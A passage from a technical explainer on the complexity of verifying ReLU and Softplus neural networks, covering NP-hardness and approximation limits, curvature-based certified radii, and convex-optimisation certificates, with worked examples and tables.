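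$$F(x) = \begin{cases} 4x - 1 & \tfrac14 \le x < \tfrac12 \\ 4x - 3 & \tfrac34 \le x \le 1 \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the first digit is 1 or 3, $F$ removes it. Otherwise $F$ gives 1, and the value stays there because $F(1) = 1$. After $n$ applications, the result is zero exactly at the $2^n$ valid encodings. For $n = 2$, the input 7/16 goes to 3/4 and then to 0, while 0.6 goes to 1 and stays there. The name comes from the pattern of zeros, since each further application replaces every zero with two new ones close to it, as in the construction of a Cantor set. Repeating one small block lets a network of modest size pick out exponentially many points.

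But $F$ jumps from 1 to 0 at 1/4 and at 3/4, so no ReLU network can compute it. Bournez and colleagues replace each jump with a steep ramp of width ε just below it. The ramps create false zeros. With $n = 2$, for instance, a ramp maps the input $\tfrac14 - \tfrac\varepsilon4$ to 1/4, which then maps to 0.

Every false zero lies within ε of a shorter encoding, such as 1/4, which has one digit instead of two. Another gadget fills in the missing digits with 1s, turning 1/4 into 5/16. An input near 1/4 then produces almost the same clause results as the valid assignment (true, true), so any clause that fails under that assignment still registers as failed.

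"Almost" has to mean very close, because the later layers can magnify a small difference exponentially. For a Boolean formula with four variables and three clauses, the paper's expression for ε gives $4^{-46}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-28}$. Such a number has only polynomially many digits, so the reduction still runs in polynomial time.

The final output is the number of failed clauses plus the result of the fractal gadget. It reaches zero somewhere on [0, 1] if the formula is satisfiable, and is at least 1/2 everywhere otherwise. Carrying the fractal gadget's result to the end takes a fourth unit, so verification on [0, 1] is NP-complete at width 4. It is not known whether the problem is still NP-hard at width 3 or width 2, though Bournez and colleagues conjecture that it is at width 2.

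| Width | Only inputs that encode assignments | All inputs in [0, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| 2 | open | open |
| 3 | NP-complete | open |
| 4 | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Counting the violations is harder still. On the encoding inputs, each zero of the width-3 network corresponds to one satisfying assignment, so counting the zeros is complete for #P, the class of problems of counting the short proofs of a "yes" answer. Deciding whether more than half of the encodings are zeros is complete for a related class, PP. Neither result is known for all of [0, 1], because the gadget that fills in digits can map several inputs to the same assignment.

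Approximating the smallest output is hard in both settings, at width 3 on the encoding inputs and at width 4 on [0, 1]. Håstad proved that, for any small η > 0, it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which no assignment satisfies more than a fraction 7/8 + η of the clauses. Since the network counts failed clauses, it is therefore NP-hard to distinguish a smallest output of 0 from one of at least $(\tfrac18 - \eta)m$, where $m$ is the number of clauses.

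### Estimating the distance to a violation

A user may care less about the smallest output than about the minimum distortion, the distance from the input to the nearest violation. A lower bound that was always within a factor of two would be useful even without the exact value. But Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved a limit on such guarantees in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*. Their result measures distortion in the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes in all coordinates. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the minimum ℓ1 distortion of a ReLU network with $n$ neurons within a ratio of $(1 - o(1)) \ln n$, where $o(1)$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. For 10,000 neurons, $\ln n$ is about 9.2.

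The reduction starts from Set Cover, the problem of finding the smallest number of given sets that together contain every element of a list. In a simplified version where inputs can only be 0 or 1, the network has one input per set and one hidden unit per element. A hidden unit turns on if at least one chosen set contains its element, and the output changes when all the hidden units are on. The original input is all zeros and each chosen set adds 1 to the ℓ1 distance, so the minimum distortion is the size of the smallest cover. Earlier work had shown that Set Cover is hard to approximate within this logarithmic ratio. The full proof also handles real-valued inputs, where an attacker could try to choose half of a set.

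Weng and colleagues added a lower bound on the running time that assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The limit on the ratio assumes only P ≠ NP.

For general ReLU networks, the 3-SAT construction from the previous section rules out even much weaker guarantees in all three norms. Suppose the formula has $k$ variables, a first layer clips every input to the range from 0 to 1, and the margin is $g - \tfrac12 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - R)$ for a large number $R$. If the formula is satisfiable, a corner of the cube is a violation, at an ℓ1 distance of $k/2$ from the centre. If it is unsatisfiable, the margin stays at 1/2 or more until $x_1$ passes $R$. A polynomial-time algorithm with a guaranteed ratio below $2R/k$ could tell these cases apart and so solve 3-SAT. Since $R$ can be as large as $2^k$, which takes only about $k$ bits to write down, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even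 an exponentially large ratio unless P = NP.

### Few ReLU units or few inputs

Exact verification is possible in polynomial time if the number of ReLU units has a fixed limit, or if the number of inputs and the depth are both fixed.

With few inputs, most activation patterns never occur. Each first-layer unit switches on or off along a line if there are two inputs, or a hyperplane if there are more. Ten lines divide the plane into at most 56 regions, so ten units with two inputs have at most 56 patterns instead of 1,024. In general, $n$ hyperplanes in $d$ dimensions create on the order of $n^d$ regions. The next layer can divide each region again.

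Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, use this to verify a network by listing the regions and solving linear programs on each. For a network with $d$ inputs, $\ell$ layers including the output layer, and at most $n$ units per layer, this takes time

$$n^{(\ell - 1)d} \cdot \mathrm{poly}(N),$$

where $N$ is the length of the description of the network and the question. This is polynomial if $\ell$ and $d$ are fixed, but the exponent quickly becomes impractical. The collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues tested have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units. The first factor is then $50^{30}$, or about $10^{51}$. That is far below the $2^{300}$ conceivable patterns, but still far too large.

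An algorithm would scale better if its running time were some function of $d$ multiplied by a fixed power of the network's size. A problem with such an algorithm is called fixed-parameter tractable, and Froese and colleagues show that verification probably isn't, even with a single hidden layer. They reduce from the problem of choosing one vertex of each colour in a graph with $k$ colours so that every two chosen vertices share an edge. Their network has only $k$ inputs, and the value of each input selects a vertex of one colour. The numbers that stand for the vertices come from a Sidon set, in which no two pairs have the same sum, so the sum of two inputs identifies the pair of vertices. The largest output is $k + k(k-1)/2$ if the required vertices exist and at least 1 lower if they do not.

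This result places verifying a network with one hidden layer at or above W[1], the first level of a hierarchy of problems that most researchers believe are not fixed-parameter tractable. Each additional layer moves the problem up a level. The paper also argues that listing the regions is essentially optimal, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Ruling out fixed-parameter tractability requires only the weaker assumption that some problem in W[1] is not fixed-parameter tractable.

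If the depth is not fixed, limiting the number of inputs does little to make verification easier. Froese and colleagues show that deciding whether a network has a positive output anywhere is NP-hard even with one input. This fits the width-4 result, since a deep network can divide a single interval into exponentially many linear pieces.

They also extend the known hardness results for the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change and so gives a certified radius. Computing it exactly is NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer, and even approximating it is NP-hard for networks with two or more. Basing a certificate on the exact Lipschitz constant therefore doesn't avoid NP-hardness in general.

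### Trained networks

Sälzer and Lange argue that real networks easily meet the conditions in their theorems, and that useful classes of networks with fast exact verification are therefore unlikely to exist. This conclusion is reasonable for classes defined by simple limits on weights or layers, but it is less informative about individual networks. A trained network whose weights take only one negative value, zero and one positive value belongs to a class that contains hard cases, but it need not be one of them. Its weights were adjusted to fit data, not chosen to represent a formula or a graph as in the reductions.

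The width-4 result is the furthest from practice, because it depends on exact arithmetic. A 32-bit input has only about four billion possible values, so a computer could test them all, and rounding would erase ramps as narrow as $10^{-28}$. The graph-cut networks don't need such steep ramps. Their hidden weights are 1 and −1, and they are hard to verify because they have many inputs, as image classifiers do.

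The approximation results are also about the worst case. Weng and colleagues, who proved the logarithmic limit, presented fast lower bounds in the same paper. On small networks, these bounds were within a factor of two to three of the exact minimum distortion, but no theorem guarantees that they will be as close on other networks.

Even large networks can be easy to verify if the set of perturbations is simple enough. The region count depends on $d$, the number of independent directions in which the input can move, which can be much smaller than the number of pixels. If an attacker can only brighten or darken an image by adding the same amount to every pixel, $d = 1$. For a network with three hidden layers of 100 units each, the factor $n^{(\ell-1)d}$ is then a million, so exact verification is feasible. If the attacker can also change the contrast, $d = 2$ and the factor is $10^{12}$. For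 an ℓ∞ ball around a 784-pixel image, it is $100^{2352}$.

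## What does Softplus provide that ReLU does not?

A Softplus network has a limit on how fast the gradient of the margin can change. With this limit, the margin and its gradient at a single input are enough to certify a ball around that input. Exact methods for ReLU networks rely instead on activation patterns, which a Softplus network doesn't have because its units never switch fully on or off.

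### The derivatives of Softplus

Softplus with sharpness β is $\sigma(x) = \frac1\beta \log(1 + e^{\beta x})$. Its first derivative is a sigmoid, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1:

$$\sigma'(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta x}}.$$

Differentiating again gives

$$\sigma''(x) = \beta\,\sigma'(x)\,\bigl(1 - \sigma'(x)\bigr).$$

The product $p(1-p)$ is at most 1/4, with equality at $p = \tfrac12$. The second derivative therefore lies between 0 and β/4, and it peaks at $x = 0$, where the slope is 1/2.

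ReLU has no such bound, because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at the kink. Two points on either side of the kink can be arbitrarily close together and their slopes still differ by 1, so no finite $K$ can limit the change in slope to $K$ per unit of distance. The slope of Softplus also rises by 1 in total, but over an interval whose width is proportional to 1/β. As β grows, the interval shrinks and the bound β/4 goes to infinity. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020) describes the second derivative of ReLU as a Dirac delta, an idealised spike with zero width and an area of 1.

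### A certified radius in closed form

Suppose that every eigenvalue of the margin's Hessian, the matrix of its second derivatives, lies between $-K$ and $K$ at every input. The gradient then changes by at most $K$ per unit of ℓ2 distance. Write $g = \|\nabla f(x)\|$ for the length of the gradient at the input $x$. At distance $s$ from $x$, the margin can fall at a rate of at most $g + Ks$. Adding this up from 0 to $r$ shows that the margin within distance $r$ is at least

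$$f(x) - rg - \tfrac12 K r^2.$$

This lower bound reaches zero at

$$r = \frac{-g + \sqrt{g^2 + 2K f(x)}}{K},$$

which is therefore a certified radius. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, derive this formula and extend it to other norms. With several rival classes, the certificate is the smallest radius among them.

A Lipschitz constant $L$ gives the simpler certificate $f(x)/L$, which is the distance to the boundary if the margin falls at the maximum rate the whole way. The curvature certificate instead uses the actual slope at $x$ and a limit on how quickly that slope can steepen.

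A network with one Softplus unit shows the difference. Let $f(x) = 2 - \mathrm{Softplus}(x)$ with β = 1, and start at $x = 0$. The margin there is $2 - \log 2 \approx 1.307$, the slope is −1/2, and the bounds are $L = 1$ and $K = 1/4$. The Lipschitz certificate is 1.31. The curvature certificate solves

$$1.307 - \frac r2 - \frac{r^2}{8} = 0,$$

which gives $r \approx 1.80$. The margin actually reaches zero at $x = \log(e^2 - 1) \approx 1.85$, so the curvature certificate covers about 97 percent of the true distance and the Lipschitz certificate about 70 percent.

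The table adds a flatter starting point and a much larger margin.

| Margin (β = 1) | Start | Lipschitz certificate | Curvature certificate | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 − Softplus(x) | 0 | 1.31 | 1.80 | 1.85 |
| 2 − Softplus(x) | −2 | 1.87 | 3.42 | 3.85 |
| 20 − Softplus(x) | 0 | 19.31 | 10.59 | 20.00 |

The curvature certificate is weak in the last row because it allows the slope to keep growing, although the slope of Softplus never exceeds 1. For large margins, the curvature certificate grows only like the square root of the margin, while the Lipschitz certificate grows in proportion to the margin. The curvature certificate is larger when $f(x) < 2L(L - g)/K$, which at $x = 0$ means a margin below 4.

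We can also combine the two bounds. At distance $s$, the margin falls at a rate of at most $g + Ks$ and also at most $L$, so we can use the smaller limit. In the last row, the first limit is smaller up to distance 2 and the second is smaller beyond that, which raises the certificate to 19.81.

For an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε in $n$ dimensions, the lower bound on the margin becomes $f(x) - \varepsilon\|\nabla f(x)\|_1 - \tfrac12 K n \varepsilon^2$. The factor $n$ appears because the ball's corners are at ℓ2 distance $\varepsilon\sqrt n$ from its center. For a 784-pixel image, the curvature term is 784 times larger than for an ℓ2 ball of the same radius, so an ℓ2 curvature bound suits ℓ2 balls much better.

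The same curvature bound can prove that a violation exists. If we move against the gradient, the margin after distance $r$ is at most $f(x) - rg + \tfrac12 K r^2$. This expression reaches zero if $g^2 \ge 2K f(x)$, and the smallest $r$ at which it does is an upper bound on the true distance. In the one-unit example, the condition fails at $x = 0$ but holds at $x = 1$, where the lower bound is 0.82, the true distance is 0.85, and the upper bound is 1.18.

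Entesari and colleagues applied both bounds to a six-layer CIFAR-10 image classifier. At an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, they certified 47.16 percent of the test images and proved that the network's robust accuracy was at most 49.74 percent. An ordinary attack gave a tighter upper limit of 48.46 percent, so the proofs of violation did not narrow the range further.

### The Hessian of a whole network

To use these formulas for a network, we need a value of $K$ that holds at every input. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, obtained one by writing the Hessian as a sum over the hidden layers. For a network with $L$ layers, let $z^{(I)}$ be the vector of weighted sums that enter the units of layer $I$. The Hessian of output $i$ is

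$$\nabla^2 z_i^{(L)} = \sum_{I=1}^{L-1} \bigl(B^{(I)}\bigr)^{T} \mathrm{diag}\Bigl(F_i^{(L,I)} \odot \sigma''\bigl(z^{(I)}\bigr)\Bigr) B^{(I)}.$$

The matrix $B^{(I)}$ contains the derivatives of $z^{(I)}$ with respect to the input, and the vector $F_i^{(L,I)}$ contains the derivatives of the output with respect to the activations of layer $I$. The symbol ⊙ means entrywise multiplication.

Each hidden unit adds one term to the Hessian. The size of the term depends on how sharply the unit's activation bends, how strongly the output depends on the unit, and the square of how fast the unit's own input changes. With one unit per layer and two hidden layers, the network is $f(x) = w_3\,\sigma(w_2\,\sigma(w_1 x))$ and the formula reduces to the ordinary chain rule:

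$$f'' = w_3\,\sigma''(z_2)\,\bigl(w_2\,\sigma'(z_1)\,w_1\bigr)^2 + w_3\,\sigma'(z_2)\,w_2\,\sigma''(z_1)\,w_1^2.$$

### Two-layer networks

With a single hidden layer, the Hessian of the margin is

$$\nabla^2 f(x) = \sum_i c_i\,\sigma''(z_i)\,w_i w_i^T,$$

where $w_i$ holds the input weights of unit $i$, and $c_i$ is its weight in the correct class's score minus its weight in the rival's. Only the factors $\sigma''(z_i)$ depend on the input, and for Softplus they lie between 0 and β/4. Singla and Feizi replace each factor with whichever extreme gives the larger or the smaller matrix. This produces two fixed matrices:

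$$P = \frac\beta4 \sum_{c_i > 0} c_i\,w_i w_i^T, \qquad N = \frac\beta4 \sum_{c_i < 0} c_i\,w_i w_i^T.$$

At every input, the eigenvalues of the Hessian lie between the smallest eigenvalue of $N$ and the largest eigenvalue of $P$.

A robustness certificate needs only the lower end of this range, because upward curvature slows the fall of the margin. The difficulty in the hardness proof also came from the kinks that bend the margin downwards. For Softplus, the lower end depends only on the units with negative $c_i$, which favour the rival class.

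As an example, take the earlier network for the larger of two numbers and replace its ReLU units with Softplus units at β = 1. The margin becomes

$$f(x) = \mathrm{Softplus}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{Softplus}(x_2) - \mathrm{Softplus}(-x_2) - 1.$$

The second and third units together still give exactly $x_2$, so their curvatures cancel. Only the first unit adds curvature to the margin. That curvature is never negative, and the eigenvalues of the Hessian lie between 0 and 0.5. The bounds from the matrices $P$ and $N$ allow each unit's curvature to vary independently, so they don't include the cancellation and give a wider range, from −0.25 to 0.65.

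### A bound from weight norms, and why it loosens with depth

In deeper networks, $B^{(I)}$ and $F^{(L,I)}$ also depend on the input, so Singla and Feizi bound them separately. Suppose that $|\sigma'| \le a$ and $|\sigma''| \le h$, which for Softplus means $a = 1$ and $h = \beta/4$. Let $\|W\|$ be the largest factor by which a matrix $W$ can stretch a vector, and $|W|$ the matrix of its absolute values. Their bound is

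$$K = h \sum_{I=1}^{L-1} \bigl(r^{(I)}\bigr)^2 \max_j S^{(L,I)}_{i,j},$$

with the recursive definitions

$$r^{(1)} = \|W^{(1)}\|, \qquad r^{(I)} = a\,\|W^{(I)}\|\,r^{(I-1)},$$

$$S^{(L,L-1)} = |W^{(L)}|, \qquad S^{(L,I)} = a\,|W^{(L)}|\,S^{(L-1,I)}.$$

For a margin, row $i$ of the last weight matrix becomes the difference between the rows of the two classes. The calculation takes little more than a few matrix products and does not depend on the input, so one value applies to every image with the same correct and rival classes.

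In the two-number example, this bound gives $K = 0.85$. The table shows how each curvature estimate affects the certificate at (3, 2), where the true ℓ2 distance for the Softplus network is 3.16.

| Curvature estimate | Range of eigenvalues | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Actual Hessian | 0 to 0.5 | 2.97 |
| Matrices $P$ and $N$ | −0.25 to 0.65 | 2.20 |
| Weight norms | −0.85 to 0.85 | 1.59 |

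The true distance is larger than the original ReLU network's √5 because the two networks compute noticeably different functions at β = 1.

The weight-norm bound loosens quickly with depth, mainly because of the factors $r^{(I)}$. Each is a product of norms, which is accurate only if the direction that one layer stretches most is also the direction that the next layer stretches most. Trained layers rarely align this way, and the formula squares the resulting overestimate. If each norm overstated the actual stretching by a factor of three, every extra layer would inflate the last term of the sum by a factor of nine.

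The bound has two smaller sources of error. Taking absolute values in $S$ removes any cancellation between positive and negative paths through the network. The bound also uses the largest slope and the largest second derivative of the same unit in different terms, although a Softplus unit cannot reach both at once because its second derivative peaks when its slope is only 1/2.

Singla and Feizi measured how loose the bound was on sigmoid networks trained without a curvature penalty on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. They compared the bound with the largest Hessian eigenvalues they found at test images.

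| Layers | Largest curvature found | Upper bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.2 | 72 | 10 |
| 3 | 19.2 | 3,295 | 171 |
| 4 | 87.0 | 343,582 | 3,949 |

The networks may have higher curvature away from the test images, so the ratios could overstate the looseness, but the trend is steep. When the curvature term dominates, the certified radius is roughly $\sqrt{2f(x)/K}$, so overstating $K$ by a factor of 3,949 shrinks the radius by a factor of about 63. Penalising the bound during training reduces both the curvature and the gap between the bound and the measured value. A four-layer network trained this way had a curvature bound of 10.2 and a measured curvature of 1.7.

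### Tighter bounds

Other bounds built from weight norms can be looser still. Dombrowski and colleagues use the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared weights. For a 1024 by 1024 matrix that stretches every direction equally, this norm is 32 times the largest stretch. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, measure curvature relative to the size of the gradient, so multiplying a function by a constant leaves its curvature unchanged. Their bound is also a sum over layers, but each layer's term is multiplied by the layer's width. They used the bound to choose which quantities to penalise in training.

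Entesari and colleagues (2024) add one layer at a time. Suppose that the layers so far have Lipschitz constant $L_k$ and curvature bound $K_k$, and that the next layer has Lipschitz constant $\ell$ and curvature bound $\kappa$. Then

$$K_{k+1} = \kappa L_k^2 + \ell K_k.$$

The first term covers changes in the slope of the new layer, and the second covers changes in the slope of the earlier layers, which the new layer can multiply by up to $\ell$.

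This bound is tighter largely because it uses a better value for $L_k$ than the product of norms. The slope of Softplus lies between 0 and 1, so we can write $\sigma(z) = z/2 + \psi(z)$, where the slope of ψ lies between −1/2 and 1/2. The linear halves of successive layers combine into one matrix product, which keeps any cancellation between the layers. For a network with one hidden layer, the Lipschitz bound falls from $\|W_2\|\|W_1\|$ to

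$$\tfrac12 \|W_2 W_1\| + \tfrac12 \|W_2\|\|W_1\|.$$

In the two-number example, this lowers the bound from 3.2 to 2.3, although the true constant is 1.

The recursion also shows that $K$ need not grow rapidly with depth. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, $K$ is at most the sum of the layers' own curvature bounds, so it grows in proportion to depth. Several designs guarantee such layers. Entesari and colleagues added a curvature penalty to one of these designs and trained it on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255 rose from 26.5 to 31.6 percent, but ordinary accuracy fell from 57.2 to 53.2 percent.

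A plain six-layer network reached a certified accuracy of 29.2 percent at that radius with the curvature penalty, compared with 12.6 percent with an earlier method based on Lipschitz constants. Its ordinary accuracy was also slightly higher with the curvature penalty. The two methods differ in both training and certificate, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the tighter bound. A separate test on MNIST isolates it by applying Singla and Feizi's certification method to the same six-layer network with each of the two curvature bounds. The new bound gave larger certified radii.

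All of these bounds hold at every input, although a certificate needs only the curvature inside the ball. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* also introduces "anchored" constants, which compare the gradient at the given input with the gradient elsewhere instead of comparing every pair of points. On MNIST networks, the anchored constants were much smaller than the global ones. *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks* (2026) computes intervals that contain every entry of the Hessian over a box of inputs, using intervals for the activation and its first two derivatives.

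Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, go one derivative further. They use the actual Hessian at the input, together with a bound $T$ on how fast the Hessian can change. The margin within distance $r$ is then at least

$$f(x) - rg - \tfrac12 \mu r^2 - \tfrac16 T r^3,$$

where $\mu$ is the strongest downward curvature at $x$, or zero if there is none. In the one-unit example, $T \approx 0.096$. Starting from $x = -2$, where the curvature is well below its maximum, the certified radius rises from 3.42 to 3.61. Starting from $x = 0$, it falls from 1.80 to 1.72, because the curvature there is already at its maximum and the cubic term only adds to the loss. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore compute the Lipschitz, curvature and third-order bounds and keep the best.

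They tested the method on a small tanh network that controls a simulated quadrotor. The procedure splits the set of inputs into smaller boxes until the bounds are tight enough. At a tolerance of 0.01, the extra derivative reduced the number of boxes from 908,000 to 120,000 and the running time from 320 to 109 seconds. At a tolerance of 0.001, the number of boxes fell by almost three quarters, but the running time fell only from 555 to 531 seconds because each box took longer to process. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) derives similar layer-by-layer bounds on second and third derivatives, also for control.

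### Other smooth activations

Any activation whose slope has a finite Lipschitz constant gives a finite curvature bound. Singla and Feizi derive the constants for Softplus, sigmoid and tanh, and direct differentiation gives the constants for the other activations.

| Activation | Largest slope | Range of second derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Softplus, sharpness β | 1 | 0 to β/4 |
| Sigmoid | 0.25 | −0.096 to 0.096 |
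| Tanh | 1 | −0.770 to 0.770 |
| ELU, α = 1 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| SiLU, $x \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$ | 1.10 | −0.037 to 0.5 |
| GELU, $x\,\Phi(x)$ | 1.13 | −0.108 to 0.798 |

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. ELU equals $x$ for positive inputs and $\alpha(e^x - 1)$ for negative ones. Entesari and colleagues give ELU as an example of an activation with no second derivative at zero that still has a curvature bound, since their method needs only a limit on how fast the slope changes. ELU has such a bound only when α = 1. For any other value, its slope jumps from α to 1 at zero, so it has no curvature bound, just as ReLU has none.

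A smaller constant in the table does not by itself mean a better certificate. Since $\tanh(x) = 2\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(2x) - 1$, we can rewrite any tanh network as a sigmoid network with larger weights. This leaves the function and its true curvature unchanged, even though the constant for sigmoid is eight times smaller. The sign of the second derivative also matters. Softplus and ELU are convex, so each unit in a two-layer network contributes to only one of the matrices $P$ and $N$, while a sigmoid or tanh unit contributes to both.

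The choice of activation also affects the curvature of trained networks. In *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021) trained versions of an 18-layer image classifier with different smooth activations on adversarial examples. The versions whose activations had larger second derivatives also had larger Hessian eigenvalues at test images.

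## How does a curvature bound turn certification into convex optimisation?

The closed-form radius in the previous section uses the margin and its gradient only at the given input. Singla and Feizi also evaluate them at other points while searching for the nearest point on the decision boundary. The curvature bound makes this search a convex problem, so its result is a valid certificate even if the search stops short of the boundary. If the search ends on the boundary, the certified radius equals the true distance to it.

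### The distance as a constrained minimisation

Let $x_0$ be a correctly classified input, so $f(x_0) > 0$. Half the squared distance from $x_0$ to the decision boundary is

$$p^* = \min_{f(x) = 0} \tfrac12 \|x - x_0\|^2.$$

The square and the factor of one half only simplify the derivatives, and the distance itself is $\sqrt{2p^*}$. The constraint makes the problem hard because the points where $f(x) = 0$ can form a complicated surface, and many points on it can be closer to $x_0$ than their neighbours without being the closest overall.

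Singla and Feizi replace the constraint with a term that adds the margin, multiplied by a number η:

$$d(\eta) = \min_x \Bigl[\tfrac12 \|x - x_0\|^2 + \eta f(x)\Bigr].$$

The number η is a Lagrange multiplier, and maximising $d(\eta)$ over η is the dual of the original problem. Every η gives a lower bound $d(\eta) \le p^*$, because the expression in brackets equals $p^*$ at the nearest boundary point, where the margin is zero, and its minimum over all inputs cannot be larger. If $d(\eta)$ is positive, $\sqrt{2d(\eta)}$ is therefore a certified radius.

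This argument holds for any margin function, but it requires the true minimum over $x$. A search that stops at a local minimum returns too large a value, so the resulting certificate could be wrong.

The curvature bound rules this out. Suppose that the eigenvalues of the Hessian of $f$ lie between $m$ and $M$ at every input, with $m < 0 < M$. The Hessian of the expression in brackets is $I + \eta \nabla^2 f(x)$. Its eigenvalues are at least $1 + \eta m$ if η is positive and at least $1 + \eta M$ if η is negative. They are never negative when

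$$-\frac1M \le \eta \le -\frac1m.$$

For these values of η, the expression is convex, so every local minimum is a global one and gradient descent can find it.

Only positive values of η are useful. If η is negative, the expression is already negative at $x_0$, so $d(\eta)$ is also negative and certifies nothing. The certificate therefore depends on $m$ but not on $M$, just as the closed-form radius depends only on how sharply the margin can bend downwards. For a deep network with the weight-norm bound $K$, $m = -K$, so the largest permitted η is $1/K$.

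### When the certificate is exact

If the minimiser for some permitted $\eta$ lies on the decision boundary, the term $\eta f(x)$ is zero there, so $d(\eta)$ is half the squared distance from $x_0$ to the minimiser. No boundary point can be closer, because $d(\eta)$ is a lower bound on half the squared distance to every boundary point. The minimiser is therefore a nearest boundary point, and the certified radius is the true distance to the boundary. Evaluating the margin at the minimiser shows whether it lies on the boundary.

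One example is the margin $f(x) = 2 - \mathrm{Softplus}(x)$ with β = 1. Its second derivative lies between −1/4 and 0, so $m = -1/4$ and η can be at most 4. The table shows the result for several values of η, with $x_0 = 0$ as the starting point.

| η | Minimiser | Margin there | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 1.511 |
| 2 | 1.69 | 0.14 | 1.849 |
| 2.14 | 1.85 | 0 | 1.855 |
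| 3 | 2.83 | −0.89 | 1.639 |
| 4 | 3.92 | −1.94 | none |

Every radius in the table is valid. The largest is the true distance, $\log(e^2 - 1) \approx 1.855$, compared with 1.80 for the closed-form certificate. For the same curvature bound, the optimised radius is never smaller than the closed-form one, because the closed form comes from solving the same problem with the margin replaced by a quadratic lower bound.

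The required value of η has a simple formula. At the minimiser, the gradient of the expression is zero, so

$$x - x_0 = -\eta \nabla f(x).$$

If $x$ is on the boundary at distance $r$ from $x_0$, then $\eta = r / \|\nabla f(x)\|$. In the example, this is 1.855/0.865, or about 2.14. The certificate is exact if this η is at most $-1/m$, which means that

$$r\,|m| \le \|\nabla f(x)\|.$$

Exactness is therefore more likely when the boundary is close, the margin is steep there and the curvature bound is small.

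The condition fails for the margin $20 - \mathrm{Softplus}(x)$. The boundary is 20 away from the input and the slope there is almost 1, so the required η is about 20. The best permitted η is 4, which gives a radius of 11.99. This is better than the closed-form radius of 10.59 but well below the Lipschitz certificate of 19.31.

The same condition explains why the method doesn't work for ReLU. For the margin $2 - \mathrm{Softplus}(x)$ with sharpness β, the limit on η is 4/β. As β grows, Softplus approaches ReLU and this limit falls to zero, while the required value stays close to 2.

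| β | Largest permitted η | Required η | Certified radius | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.14 | 1.855 | 1.855 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.03 | 1.991 | 1.991 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 2.00 | 1.199 | 2.000 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 2.00 | 0.398 | 2.000 |

At β = 2 the certificate falls about 0.0002 short of being exact. For large β, the radius shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt\beta$, although the function hardly changes. In the ReLU limit, only η = 0 remains, and it gives no certificate because $d(0) = 0$.

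### Computing the certificate

The derivative of $d(\eta)$ is the margin at the minimiser, so increasing η improves the bound if that margin is positive, and decreasing η improves it if the margin is negative. Singla and Feizi therefore halve the permitted interval for η up to 30 times, using the sign of the margin to choose which half to keep.

For each η, they find the minimiser with up to 20 steps of the form

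$$x \leftarrow \frac{x_0 + |\eta| K x - \eta \nabla f(x)}{1 + |\eta| K}.$$

Each step minimises a quadratic function that lies above the true expression and touches it at the current point, so the value never rises. One certificate needs at most 600 gradient evaluations. On MNIST, certification took about 0.2 seconds per image for two-layer networks and 0.8 seconds for four-layer networks, with images processed in batches.

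A search that stops early returns a value slightly above the minimum. For positive η, the excess is at most $\|g\|^2 / (2(1 + \eta m))$, where $g$ is the gradient of the whole expression at the last point. A rigorous implementation should subtract this bound from the returned value. The correction matters most when η is close to its limit, because the denominator is then near zero and the descent is slow.

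Singla and Feizi define their certificate as the distance from $x_0$ to the minimiser. This distance equals $\sqrt{2d(\eta)}$ when the certificate is exact, but is smaller when the margin at the minimiser is positive. With a margin of $20 - \mathrm{Softplus}(x)$, for example, the distance is 3.92, while $\sqrt{2d(\eta)}$ is 11.99.

### The worst perturbation in a ball

The same idea applies to the attack problem, which is to find the smallest margin within distance ρ of $x_0$. Here the multiplier goes with the distance constraint:

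$$d_{\text{attack}}(\eta) = \min_x \Bigl[f(x) + \frac\eta2 \bigl(\|x - x_0\|^2 - \rho^2\bigr)\Bigr], \qquad \eta \ge 0.$$

Inside the ball, the added term is zero or negative, so the minimum is at most the smallest margin in the ball. The Hessian of the expression is $\nabla^2 f(x) + \eta I$, so the problem is convex when $\eta \ge -m$. If the minimiser lies exactly ρ from $x_0$, the added term is zero and the minimiser is the worst perturbation in the ball.

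For the margin $2 - \mathrm{Softplus}(x)$ with β = 1 and ρ = 1, the worst input is $x = 1$, where the margin is 0.69. The required η is the slope at that point divided by ρ, which gives 0.73. This is above the minimum of 0.25, so the solution is exact.

In general, exactness requires $\rho\,|m| \le \|\nabla f(x)\|$ at the worst input, which is the earlier condition with ρ in place of the distance to the boundary. Finding the worst perturbation in a small ball is therefore often easier than finding the nearest boundary point. For the margin $20 - \mathrm{Softplus}(x)$, the attack problem can be solved exactly up to ρ = 3.92, although the boundary is 20 away.

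### Training with a curvature penalty

Without special training, the curvature bounds of deep networks are too large for useful certificates. Singla and Feizi add the bound to the training loss:

$$\ell\bigl(z^{(L)}(x_0), y\bigr) + \gamma K(W, y, t).$$

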